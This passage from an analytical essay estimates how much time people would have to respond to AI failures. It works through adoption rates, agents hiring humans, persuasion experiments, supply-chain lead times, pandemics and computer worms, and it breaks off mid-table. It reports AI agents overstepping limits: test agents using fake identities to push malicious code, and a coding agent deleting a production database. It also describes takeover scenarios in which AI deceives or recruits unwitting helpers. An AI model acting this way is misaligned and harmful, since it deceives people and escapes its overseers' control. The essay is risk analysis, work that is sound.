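ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own systems, so OpenAI could withdraw the flattering model without changing code on millions of separate computers. That made the reversal easier than it was for the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update in 2024 disabled its customers' computers. Central control speeds up both the spread of a bad update and its removal, but removal does not undo the harm to users who have already acted on the model's advice, for example by leaving a job.

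Narayanan and Kapoor recognise the danger of a shared system. They give the example of a single AI agent that controls almost every consumer device, and say that if it misbehaved, it would be little comfort that the company would later go out of business. They see this mainly as a problem of concentrated power and propose decentralisation, with many different systems instead of one. That would limit how many people a bad update could reach. It would help less if the competing products were all built on the same underlying model, because a fault in that model could appear in all of them.

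### AI companies don't wait for anyone else

AI developers can use a new model before their customers can, and the AI Futures Project points out that developers are unusually good at using AI. Anthropic's own figures suggest that adoption inside a developer can be very fast. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development says that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Over roughly the same six months, the share of US firms using AI at all rose by about five percentage points.

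Anthropic sells the product and reported these figures itself, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them. It used its own models to make the ratings behind the second figure, and people still supervise the work that Claude leads. The share of code a model writes is also a poor measure of how carefully people check it. Even if the true figures were half as high, Anthropic would still have changed how it works in about a year. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that kind of change to take decades across the economy.

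Sceptics could reply that a developer is the best place for a failure to happen, since its staff know the model, can read its records and can switch it off. They should therefore be able to respond quickly once they detect a failure, but detection can be slow. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to find that its own agents were probably responsible.

### How many places fail, and how fast each one fails

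Slow adoption limits the number of places where an AI system can fail. It may also give people more time to respond, depending on how the harm accumulates.

Suppose a bad update makes every organisation that uses a system do 1 unit of harm an hour, people notice at once, and the damage threshold is 1,000 units in total. With 10 users the response window is 100 hours, and with 100 users it is 10 hours. If the developer needs 24 hours to reverse the update, it succeeds only when there are fewer than about 42 users. Slow adoption gives the developer much more time in this example, but each new user shortens the window, so a response that is fast enough this year may be too slow in a few years even if it still takes 24 hours.

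Slow adoption adds much less time to respond if the harm spreads by doubling. Starting in 10 places instead of 100 adds a little over three doubling times, or about three hours and 20 minutes if the harm doubles every hour. Slow adoption can still prevent the worst outcome if the harm can only spread between users of the system and there are too few of them to reach the threshold.

The speed of adoption makes no difference when the feared outcome happens in one place. The coding agent that deleted a founder's production database in 2025 would have done it just as quickly if nobody else had been using the product.

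A drawback of having few users is that rare faults take longer to show up. If a fault occurs once in every 10,000 uses, a system used 100 times a day will typically run for more than two months before it appears, while one used a million times a day will show it about 100 times on the first day. The less-used system does less harm in the meantime, but its users may take two months without the fault as proof that the system is safe and give it more authority just before the fault appears.

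Finally, limiting the number of users doesn't protect people whom AI can harm without their using it. A chatbot's mistake can harm a patient who has never used one if their doctor consults it, and OpenAI's agents could attack Hugging Face whether or not it had adopted them.

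## How far does an AI depend on people cooperating with it?

Unless a robot is available, an AI system needs a person to do anything away from a computer, such as carrying a parcel, unlocking a laboratory or repairing a generator. Sceptics count this as a strong social friction, because people are slow and often suspicious, and any of them can refuse a request or report it. A refusal slows the harm, and a report also ends the detection delay if it reaches someone able to act.

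The need for cooperation adds more or less time depending on how the system gets people to cooperate. It can pay, deceive or persuade them, or use authority that somebody has already given it.

### Payment

RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people, opened in February 2026. An agent can post a task, pick a worker and release the payment through a software interface. The site advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that by hiring people, an agent gains all their physical abilities, such as driving a car or moving objects.

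So far the site has many more willing workers than work. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. Only 37 were marked "completed", and 35 of those showed no filled places. Across all the listings, workers had filled fewer than 3% of about 12,000 places. WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered himself for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026) later counted 779 listings, of which 404 were already cancelled.

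Nobody knows how many of the employers are AI systems. In the later count, only 72 of the 779 listings had a label naming an agent or bot. The site's founder told Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, that most listings come from people who run or use agents. But the labels are unreliable. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of their 303 listings had arrived through software interfaces, and all 99 were labelled "human". People can use those interfaces too, but one account posted 20 listings typically 28 seconds apart, too fast for someone typing.

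Once someone takes a job, there is little delay beyond the time the job itself takes. In Budapest, an artist testing the site paid someone $70 to stand in a square for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them. In Porto, someone accepted €9 to walk slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and film it, though the listing gave no reason. These are small, legal errands, and none of the counts shows an agent hiring a team for months of skilled work.

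Some workers are wary. An agent offered Rogers $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material, and when he hesitated it sent him ten messages in 24 hours, which put him off. The platform itself did not screen requests for abuse at the time. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules and tested them on the listings. The rules flagged 52 listings, of which 51 were abusive, such as requests to create accounts in bulk. More careful wording would get past these rules, but they would have added some friction at almost no cost.

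### Deception

Someone who takes a paid job at least knows they are working for somebody. An AI system can also hide who is asking or why.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that its own test agents had taken actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, using seven models. Agents took 19 such actions across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

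In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer decides whether to accept it. The agent used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

One person's check was enough here because the code couldn't enter the project without approval. But the refusal did not stop the agent. The activity began on 25 July and went undetected for up to three days, until AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving one of its systems on 28 July. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. That was quick enough partly because the people the agents approached had not given them what they needed.

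AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so the count doesn't measure how often publicly available models would behave this way. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible within the rules. AISI cannot yet say whether the agents were treating the people they contacted as real or as part of a fictional test, but it says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

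An agent that fails with one person can try another. Suppose it approaches people one after another, and each independently complies with probability q or makes a report that stops the agent with probability r. Otherwise they ignore it. The chance that somebody complies before anybody stops it is

q / (q + r).

Suppose an agent asks people for help one after another until someone complies or someone reports it and it is stopped. If 1% comply and 4% report it, the agent succeeds one time in five. If only 0.5% report it, the agent succeeds two times in three, even though 99% of people don't comply. If nobody reports it, the agent eventually succeeds. Refusal therefore protects people reliably only when enough of those who refuse also tell someone who can stop the agent.

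### Persuasion

An AI system could also openly try to persuade people to do what it wants. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be much better than trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at persuading people to act against their own interest. They reason that people's reactions are partly unpredictable, so skilled humans are already close to the best anyone could do.

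Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the usual tests of persuasion provide little evidence about whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. In some tests, researchers only ask subjects whether they believe a claim after talking to the AI, which requires no sacrifice. In others, the sacrifice is small, such as donating a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do of their own accord.

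A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with people of proven persuasive skill in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers randomly assigned each person to discuss the proposal with an AI system or a human persuader, or to have a non-political control chat, and didn't tell them whether their partner was human.

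The human persuaders had strong incentives, with prizes of up to £1,000 for most groups. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and had about eight paid hours to research them. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, beyond the control chat | AI's lead over them |
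|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary recruits | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The coached debaters had studied the AI that beat them and seen what it would have written in their place. Their row compares them with the AI systems in their own experiment. By that measure they trailed by 6.0 points before coaching, and coaching closed about a third of the gap, though their own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

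AI's advantage over human debaters in persuading people seems to come from how much it can write. It sent about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters sent 54 words after about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to replies of human length and speed, it did as well as the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed people's views more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

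In the fourth experiment, each of 2,888 people had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control chat. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

These experiments are not a real test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. The donors gave away money, but only a twentieth of the sum in the test Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed, and it went to a well-known charity. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves call the donation low-stakes. The humans also worked alone and couldn't paste in prepared text, so the experiments didn't test a team with simple tools. Such a team might catch up, since AI lost its lead when it wrote no more than a person could.

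The results weaken the reason for the prediction. AI moved people 50% further than world-class debaters did, which could not have happened if skilled humans were close to the limit of persuasion. Skilled humans may still be close to the limit for requests that would make people lose their job or their liberty, but nobody has tested those at this scale.

Even if the prediction is right, it gives only limited assurance that people would have time to respond. Swindlers already persuade people to act against their own interest, and an AI system only as persuasive as a competent swindler could hold thousands of conversations at once. It wouldn't need superhuman persuasion, because it could fail with nearly everyone and still find some people who cooperate. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about scams, which used to be limited by the supply of human workers.

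The remaining delay comes mostly from getting people's attention. The participants in the experiments were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, while people usually give a stranger's message a few seconds. Websites and messaging services that verify their users can keep an AI system from reaching people at all. The experiments also involved only strangers, and people may resist a stranger more when a friend or colleague is telling them the opposite.

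Persuasion also wears off. In a follow-up in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither AI's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable after four and a half months. An AI needs only one successful conversation to get a quick favour, but it would probably need many to carry out a plan lasting a year, and each gives the person another chance to become suspicious.

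### Authority already delegated

An AI system doesn't have to win anyone's cooperation if an organisation has already given it a password, a budget or permission to change records. The person who granted the access cooperated in advance, usually for a different purpose. For example, a coding agent deleted a founder's production database using access it already had, so nobody had a chance to refuse.

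Delegated authority can also give an AI access to the other routes. An account called "Cursor Agent", apparently a coding assistant running inside a programmer's editor, posted seven listings for software and design work on RentAHuman. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that such an assistant could pass work to strangers without the programmer knowing, though they can't rule out that a person was behind the account.

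Narayanan and Kapoor want people to stay in control of AI, but their Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that requiring a person to approve every action usually fails. Doing so removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer starts approving actions without checking them or a less careful competitor wins. They prefer to give a system only the access its task requires, monitor it for unusual behaviour, and make its actions reversible where possible. Delegation therefore leaves only as much delay as somebody chose to build in, which is close to none for an agent with broad permissions and no monitoring.

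### Helpers who don't know they are helping

Suspicion and reporting protect people only if they realise that something is wrong. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that they may not, because an AI system could bribe or persuade someone who has no idea an AI is involved to mix proteins that a company has made to order. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), argues that AI systems could recruit human allies in many ways, including deception, threats and genuine promises. On his account, some helpers might know they were working for an AI and still not report it.

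Sceptics can reply that a catastrophe is a large project. It would need many people over a long time, and only one of them has to talk. If each of n helpers independently reports with probability p, then

chance of no report = (1 − p)^n.

| Helpers | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 60% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% | almost zero |

If each helper has a 1% chance of reporting, a project with 69 helpers has only an even chance of staying secret. Secrecy also becomes less likely over time. If each of 20 helpers has a 1% chance of reporting in any given month, the chance that nobody reports is 82% after one month but only 9% after a year. Somebody is as likely as not to report within about three and a half months. If the project needs a year, a report by then leaves more than eight months to respond, which is long compared with most failures.

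This is a good argument against plans that need hundreds of people who understand what they are doing, but it is much weaker when each helper sees only a harmless fragment. The person walking in circles in Porto, for example, had nothing to report. If dividing the work reduces p, the chance that any one helper reports something, from 1% to 0.01%, there is a 90% chance that none of a thousand helpers will. But dividing the work takes more helpers and more coordination, and somebody or something has to put the pieces together. Some jobs are also hard to disguise.

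The formula also assumes that helpers report independently, which they won't if they have all heard the same cover story. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the story is completely convincing and nobody reports, and a 50% chance that it has a flaw and each helper has a 2% chance of reporting. Each helper's overall chance of reporting is still 1%, but with 100 helpers the chance that nobody reports rises from 37% to 57%.

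A report also has to reach someone who believes it and can act. If a project has 100 helpers, each with a 1% chance of reporting it, and every report leads to action, the project has a 37% chance of going unchallenged. If only one report in ten leads to action, each helper's chance of prompting action is 0.1%, and the project's chance of going unchallenged rises to 90%. If half of the reports led to action, that chance would fall to 61%, even if the helpers were no more suspicious.

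## How much time do factories, laboratories and supply chains add?

An AI system that has found people to work for it still has to wait for equipment to be made, designs to be tested and goods to be delivered. Manufacturing and testing can take years. Delivery is usually quicker, especially for small items. A courier can take a parcel across the world in a few days, while a container ship sailing from Shanghai to Rotterdam at 16 knots needs about 27 days through the Suez Canal, or 36 around the south of Africa.

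### Lead times

A *lead time* is the wait between ordering or starting something and being able to use it. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, measured lead times for chip plants built between 1990 and 2020. The US National Infrastructure Advisory Council reported in 2024 on lead times for the large transformers that connect power stations and cities to the grid. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates lead times for data centres and power lines, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes typical lengths for drug trials.

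| What | Typical lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chip plant, from first construction to first production | 682 days worldwide, 736 in the United States | VerWey |
| Large power transformer, from order to delivery | 80 to 210 weeks | Advisory Council |
| Data centre | 2 to 3 years | International Energy Agency |
| Long-distance power line in a rich country | 4 to 8 years | International Energy Agency |
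| Last phase of a drug trial before approval | 1 to 4 years | FDA |

These delays are long compared with almost any response time, but they are not physical minimums. Chip plants in Japan took 584 days to build on average, about five months less than in the United States, a gap that physical limits such as the time concrete takes to set don't explain. Much of the wait for a transformer is a queue at the few factories that make them. The AI company xAI says it built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days in 2024, partly by moving into an empty factory and bringing in its own gas turbines. So part of the delay comes from permits, queues and budgets, and a rich or persuasive enough party can shorten it. Other delays are harder to shorten. For example, a modern chip takes about three months to go through a plant's processing steps, even without a queue.

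Lead times protect people only against failures that depend on something not yet built. A plan that required a new chip plant would give people well over a year to respond, and the plant would be hard to hide. They would not get that time if the plan used existing data centres and transformers. Lead times can also slow the response. If a failure destroyed a large transformer in seconds, the replacement could take four years to arrive.

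### Learning by experiment

Designing a vaccine can take a small fraction of the time needed to develop and authorise it. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the design of their Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, so instant design would have saved only two days. The first volunteer received a dose 63 days after the design was ready, and US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 340 days after the design was ready.

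That overstates the case a little, because Moderna's first design worked and most drug candidates fail. A better designer would also save the time that people now spend testing the failures. When each experiment depends on the result of the last,

time spent learning = number of rounds × length of one round.

A more capable system needs fewer rounds of experiments, and more equipment lets a laboratory run several experiments at once. Neither changes how fast cells grow, which is the first limit on Amodei's list. If each round takes two weeks, fifty rounds take almost two years and five take ten weeks. Even a design that works the first time takes two weeks to confirm. The dispute over short cuts is mostly about how many rounds a very capable system would need.

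### Could a superintelligence skip the experiments?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) thinks factories, laboratories and supply chains might add almost no time. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he imagined a superintelligence that could work out how proteins fold. It would design useful proteins, order them by email from laboratories that already sold such molecules, and pay somebody to mix the deliveries or trick them into doing it. The mixture would form a primitive molecular machine that could build better machines. Some suppliers advertised delivery within 72 hours, so he guessed that the whole process might take about a week.

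For a mind running a million times faster than a human one, that week would be more than 19,000 years of thinking time. The system would aim to acquire what he calls *rapid infrastructure*, equipment that can act on the world about as fast as the system thinks. Once it had this, people would no longer have time to react. The response window would be the week before the equipment worked, and only if somebody noticed the orders.

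He offers the week as an illustration, and says that a smarter mind would probably find a better route. This makes the argument hard to refute, since showing that one route fails doesn't rule out the others. It also makes the week hard to rely on as an estimate. A week allows about one delivery, so the design would have to work the first time, and he gives no evidence that it would. AI systems have since become very good at predicting how proteins fold, but no one has built such a machine. These systems are far from superintelligent, though, so this isn't a fair test.

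titotal's *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023) examines a later version of the idea, from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, in which tiny self-copying machines made of diamond-like material spread through the atmosphere. The nearest real research is *diamondoid mechanosynthesis*, which aims to build structures by pushing atoms into place with a very fine tip. In the early 2000s a group called the Nanofactory Collaboration planned to master the basic steps by 2023 and sell working nanofactories by 2030.

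Nobody in the project ever placed a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface outside a simulation. Its published work was nearly all theory and simulation. In one simulation, the better of two tip designs failed to place the pair four times out of five. In a later simulation by the group, the tip succeeded every time, which titotal finds hard to believe. The calculations also suggested that two tips would stick together if they touched. Only one team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, tried experiments. After ten months it had a few blurry images of the diamond surface, so it switched to silicon, which is easier to work with.

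A problem that is hard to foresee from theory stopped the experiments. When the tip lost its shape on silicon, the team could restore it by pressing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so they repeatedly had to take the tip to a metal sample, repair it and bring it back. titotal guesses that at the current rate of research such nanofactories are at least 60 years away, if they are possible at all. Moriarty told titotal that Yudkowsky's scenario was a very long way off. But according to IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he also thinks that the chemist Richard Smalley, a prominent critic of the idea, misunderstood parts of it and raised flawed objections.

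The sixty-year figure assumes the current rate of progress, so it is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. titotal restricts the main analysis of AI to the next decade or so and assumes no sudden leap in intelligence. Within those limits, the case for slow progress is strong. Researchers have to check their approximate calculations by experiment. A high-quality simulation can take days or weeks even on a supercomputer, and people still have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last experiment went wrong.

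Sarah Constantin reaches a similar conclusion in *Rethinking AI*, and her view carries some weight because she gives up most of her earlier scepticism about AI in the same essay. In 2023 she doubted that current methods would lead to real minds, but she now expects the industry to build them eventually. She still thinks AI can master the physical world only through contact with it, because papers and manuals don't contain enough of what experimenters know for an AI to invent things that work first time. She offers to bet that no drug will enter clinical trials without a laboratory test before the animal tests. If she is right, the number of rounds of experiments can't fall to zero. She doesn't estimate how many would remain, and she could win her bet even if AI cut the number by nine-tenths.

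She also thinks she was wrong to treat cost and difficulty as lasting obstacles. She had expected nobody to pay for AI-trained robots, but investors then put hundreds of millions of dollars into them. High cost is therefore a weak friction when the potential payoff is large enough.

One commenter on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* accepts that ordinary human science won't build such machines soon, but asks whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. Both sides of the exchange agree that some self-copying machine more impressive than a bacterium is very probably possible, and that a civilisation with a whole galaxy's resources could find it. They disagree about what would delay a smaller effort.

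The commenter is unsure whether experiments or computing power would be the bottleneck, and thinks that with a cooperative nation to do the manual work, the superintelligences could build an automated laboratory in a year or two. titotal thinks experiments would be the bottleneck. He argues that a system relying on human technicians would work at human speed, and that replacing them would first require building the automated laboratory with human labour, which would probably take more than a few years. He thinks the cooperating nation would also be likely to leak. The commenter puts the chance of some kind of powerful nanofactory at about 50%, but calls this a guess and says titotal's figures look like guesses too.

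Nobody knows how many experiments it would take to build such a machine, and it is hard to see how anybody could know before building one. The estimates of a week and of several decades are therefore mostly guesses. Neither settles whether AI is dangerous, because a superintelligence might have easier ways to take over. The commenter agrees that superintelligences would probably find better ways if nanotechnology took ten years or more.

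Some people who expect very rapid progress also expect experiments to slow it. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. It predicts the largest gains in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development.

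It also points out that institutions would not speed up to match. If the events of the past century had happened ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. Slow experiments would therefore give people less time to respond than the lead times suggest, because several new technologies could arrive while a government was still deciding about the first.

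### How fast could robots and factories multiply?

Physical friction would also shrink if machines could build more machines. Today, a company that builds a second factory has to find workers for it, which limits growth. Forethought and others study what would happen without that limit, and call the result an *industrial explosion*. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) includes an interview with Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving who has made one of the more careful estimates.

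*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work people do and can therefore operate robots, which Binder thinks are already good enough mechanically. He assumes no new technology and no superintelligence. He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and tables of the equipment each industry holds. From these he calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if all its output went into expanding it. He treats robots and computer chips as goods the system produces like any other.

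| Assumption | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Fully automated economy, everything reinvested | About 1 year |
| The same, allowing for construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Half of output goes to people instead | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Today's economy, starting the change now | Several years for the first doubling |

The last row matters most for the response window, because an automated economy would have to grow out of the present one. In Binder's model of this transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. The number of robots rises from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. He argues that a small set of jobs that machines can't do would not delay this growth for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow twentyfold before the economy ran out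 of workers.

The tables show what industry needs to expand, but not the permits, lawsuits and local opposition that determine whether it is allowed to. Binder expects regulation to slow the robots' spread, but he thinks stopping it entirely would be very hard, since a country that refused the robots would fall behind one that accepted them. The person who shared the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum liked his article but thought it showed only that an industrial explosion is possible, while giving very little indication of how likely it is. That seems fair, because the calculation gives an upper limit for 2017 methods, which better methods could raise.

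Even at the maximum rate, an automated industry would double slowly compared with how quickly AI failures can unfold. Suppose an out-of-control automated industry starts at 1% of the size of today's economy. It would have to double 6.6 times to match that economy, which would take more than six years if it doubled every year and about 13 if it doubled every two. People would notice the construction and have years to respond, but they might lack the will. Binder points out that the profits would be enormous, that every country would have to hold back, and that a country with a two-year head start would have four times the production of its rivals if its economy doubled yearly.

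The doubling time also stops mattering once the machines exist. If tens of millions of robots run on the same model, a faulty update could reach them all in a day or two, as OpenAI's flattering model reached its users. The years spent building the robots would not add to the response window, because they would have passed before the failure began. They would help only if people had used them to build in restrictions.

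### Infections need no factories

Some physical things already copy themselves. An infection doesn't need a factory or a supply chain to spread, because the people who catch it make more of it and pass it on. Infection is the main exception to the argument that physical friction adds time to respond, and it doesn't depend on any disputed technology.

Suppose infections double every three days. Pellis and colleagues, whose work on Covid-19 came up earlier, estimated that the disease spread at this rate in Europe before distancing measures slowed it. To go from 100 infections to 10 million takes

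log2(10,000,000 / 100) = 16.6 doublings,

or about 50 days. If doctors noticed the outbreak only at 1,000 infections, about 40 days would remain, and at 10,000 about 30.

The international target for developing a vaccine is twice as long as the longest of these windows. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, launched the *100 Days Mission* in 2021 with the backing of the G7 governments. It aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation 100 days after scientists recognise a new pandemic threat. Nobody has yet done this for a new disease. In 2020, the first authorisation of a Covid-19 vaccine after large-scale trials came a record 326 days after the genome was published.

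At this speed, a vaccine that met the target would arrive about 50 days too late to keep infections below 10 million. Most people would still be waiting for a dose at that point, because factories have to make billions of them. Real epidemics slow as people become immune or stay at home, so infections would not keep doubling at this rate until day 100. For infections to take 100 days to reach 10 million, they would have to double only once every six days from the first day.

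The time for a vaccine therefore has to come from early restrictions on contact, which also take time to work. Pellis and colleagues found that the effect of distancing typically showed up nine days after it began. At this speed, infections double three times in nine days. To stop at 10 million infections, a government would have to act by about day 41, when there were 1.25 million. If it waited until there were 10 million, infections would reach about 80 million before the measures had any visible effect.

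Ten million infections is an arbitrary threshold, and the harm they would do depends on the disease. If the disease spread more slowly, with infections doubling every ten days, the same growth would take 166 days, and the 100-day target would be fast enough.

### The friction in preparation

Causing the first infections still requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and obtaining these takes time. But these delays come before doctors have anything to notice, so they don't lengthen the window between the first cases and the threshold. These requirements help by making people fail or by giving others a chance to catch them.

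The best evidence on practical skill is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of biology tasks. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%), so the difference is too small to be meaningful.

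The trial supports the sceptics' view that instructions are not enough, since more than nine in ten people failed even with an expert-sounding assistant to consult. But it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times, which includes both no effect and a large one.

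The trial also used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. It measured how much those models helped beginners. It doesn't show how much a 2026 model would help, or how much any model would help someone who already has laboratory training.

People can also deliberately add friction to preparation. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a good reason to want it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of defence. It barely delays honest customers, and it gives someone a reason to investigate at a stage when nothing else would attract attention.

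Much of this screening is voluntary. Many of the largest suppliers have screened orders since 2009 through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. In 2024 the White House issued a framework requiring researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 an executive order required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Britain published voluntary guidance for suppliers in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would place legal duties on suppliers, but the European Parliament and member states must agree on it before it takes effect.

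Voluntary screening has the same weakness as refusing an AI system's request without telling anyone. A customer turned away by one supplier can try others until it finds one that doesn't check. If suppliers report suspicious orders to someone who can compare them, each refusal also gives a warning before the first infection, and so before the 50 days start.

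## How fast can harm spread through computer networks?

Covid-19 cases took about three days to double because the virus had to grow in one person before it could reach the next. A *worm*, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, can spread as soon as it infects a computer. In January 2003, the number of computers infected by a worm called Slammer doubled about every 8.5 seconds.

### The Slammer worm

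Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructed its spread partly from traffic sent to a block of otherwise unused internet addresses. The worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in all. The group's preliminary analysis, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute.

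Each infected machine sent copies of the worm to addresses picked at random. The whole worm fitted into a single 404-byte packet, which was enough to infect a vulnerable machine, so the sender never waited for a reply. Machines infected by an earlier worm, Code Red, had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply. The number of machines infected by Code Red doubled about every 37 minutes.

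Slammer's scanning rate roughly accounts for its measured speed. Early on, each copy sent about 4,000 packets a second. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so with 75,000 vulnerable machines, about one packet in 57,000 reached a vulnerable machine. At that rate, each copy found a new victim about every 14 seconds. Because the victims started sending packets too, the number of infected machines would double about every ten seconds. The true number of vulnerable machines was probably above 75,000, which would make the doubling a little faster.

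Growing from one machine to 75,000 takes log2(75,000) = 16.2 doublings. At 8.5 seconds each, that is about 2.3 minutes.

In reality, the worm took up to ten minutes to cause most of the infections because it ran out of bandwidth. After about three minutes, the copies together were sending more than 55 million packets a second, roughly what 14,000 machines would have sent at the early rate. Many connections could carry no more, so newly infected machines competed with older ones for the same capacity, and some networks shut down under the load. More and more packets also went to machines that already had the worm. Limited bandwidth was almost the only physical friction left, and it delayed the spread by a few minutes.

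People responded well by ordinary standards. Within an hour, many sites were blocking Slammer's packets, which were easy to recognise and used a channel that few important services needed. But the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine long before the first filters were in place, so they reduced traffic without limiting the spread. If Slammer had doubled as slowly as Code Red, it would have needed about ten hours to reach 75,000 machines, and a response one hour after launch would have left nine hours to limit the spread. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic.

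The Slammer worm carried no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights, failures in Bank of America's cash machines and the loss of data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. The traffic also made the worm easy to notice. If the worm had stopped sending after ten minutes, investigators might have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found some of the infected machines.

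A security researcher found the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft released a *patch*, a software update that fixes a flaw, before the public learned of the problem. Administrators had about six months to install the patch before the worm was launched, but tens of thousands of machines still didn't have it. Once the worm was spreading, people had practically no time to respond by hand.

A worm like Slammer would spread quickly even if the vulnerable program had fewer users. If only 20,000 machines ran it, random packets would hit them less often, so infections would double every 32 seconds instead of every 8.5. Moore and colleagues estimate that the worm could still reach all of them in under an hour.

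### The CrowdStrike update

A failure can spread widely without an attacker. Many airlines, banks and hospitals use security software from CrowdStrike, which regularly sends the software new instructions for recognising attacks. On 19 July 2024, one set of instructions crashed the computers that received it. *Cyber Resiliency* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, attributes the outage to human error.

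The instructions required the software to check 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. When it tried to read the missing one, Windows crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody had caught the mismatch because the tests and the first few real updates of this type accepted any value for the 21st item, so the software never needed to read it. Several updates in March and April therefore succeeded without exposing the fault.

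CrowdStrike gives the times in its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) and its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024).

| July 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
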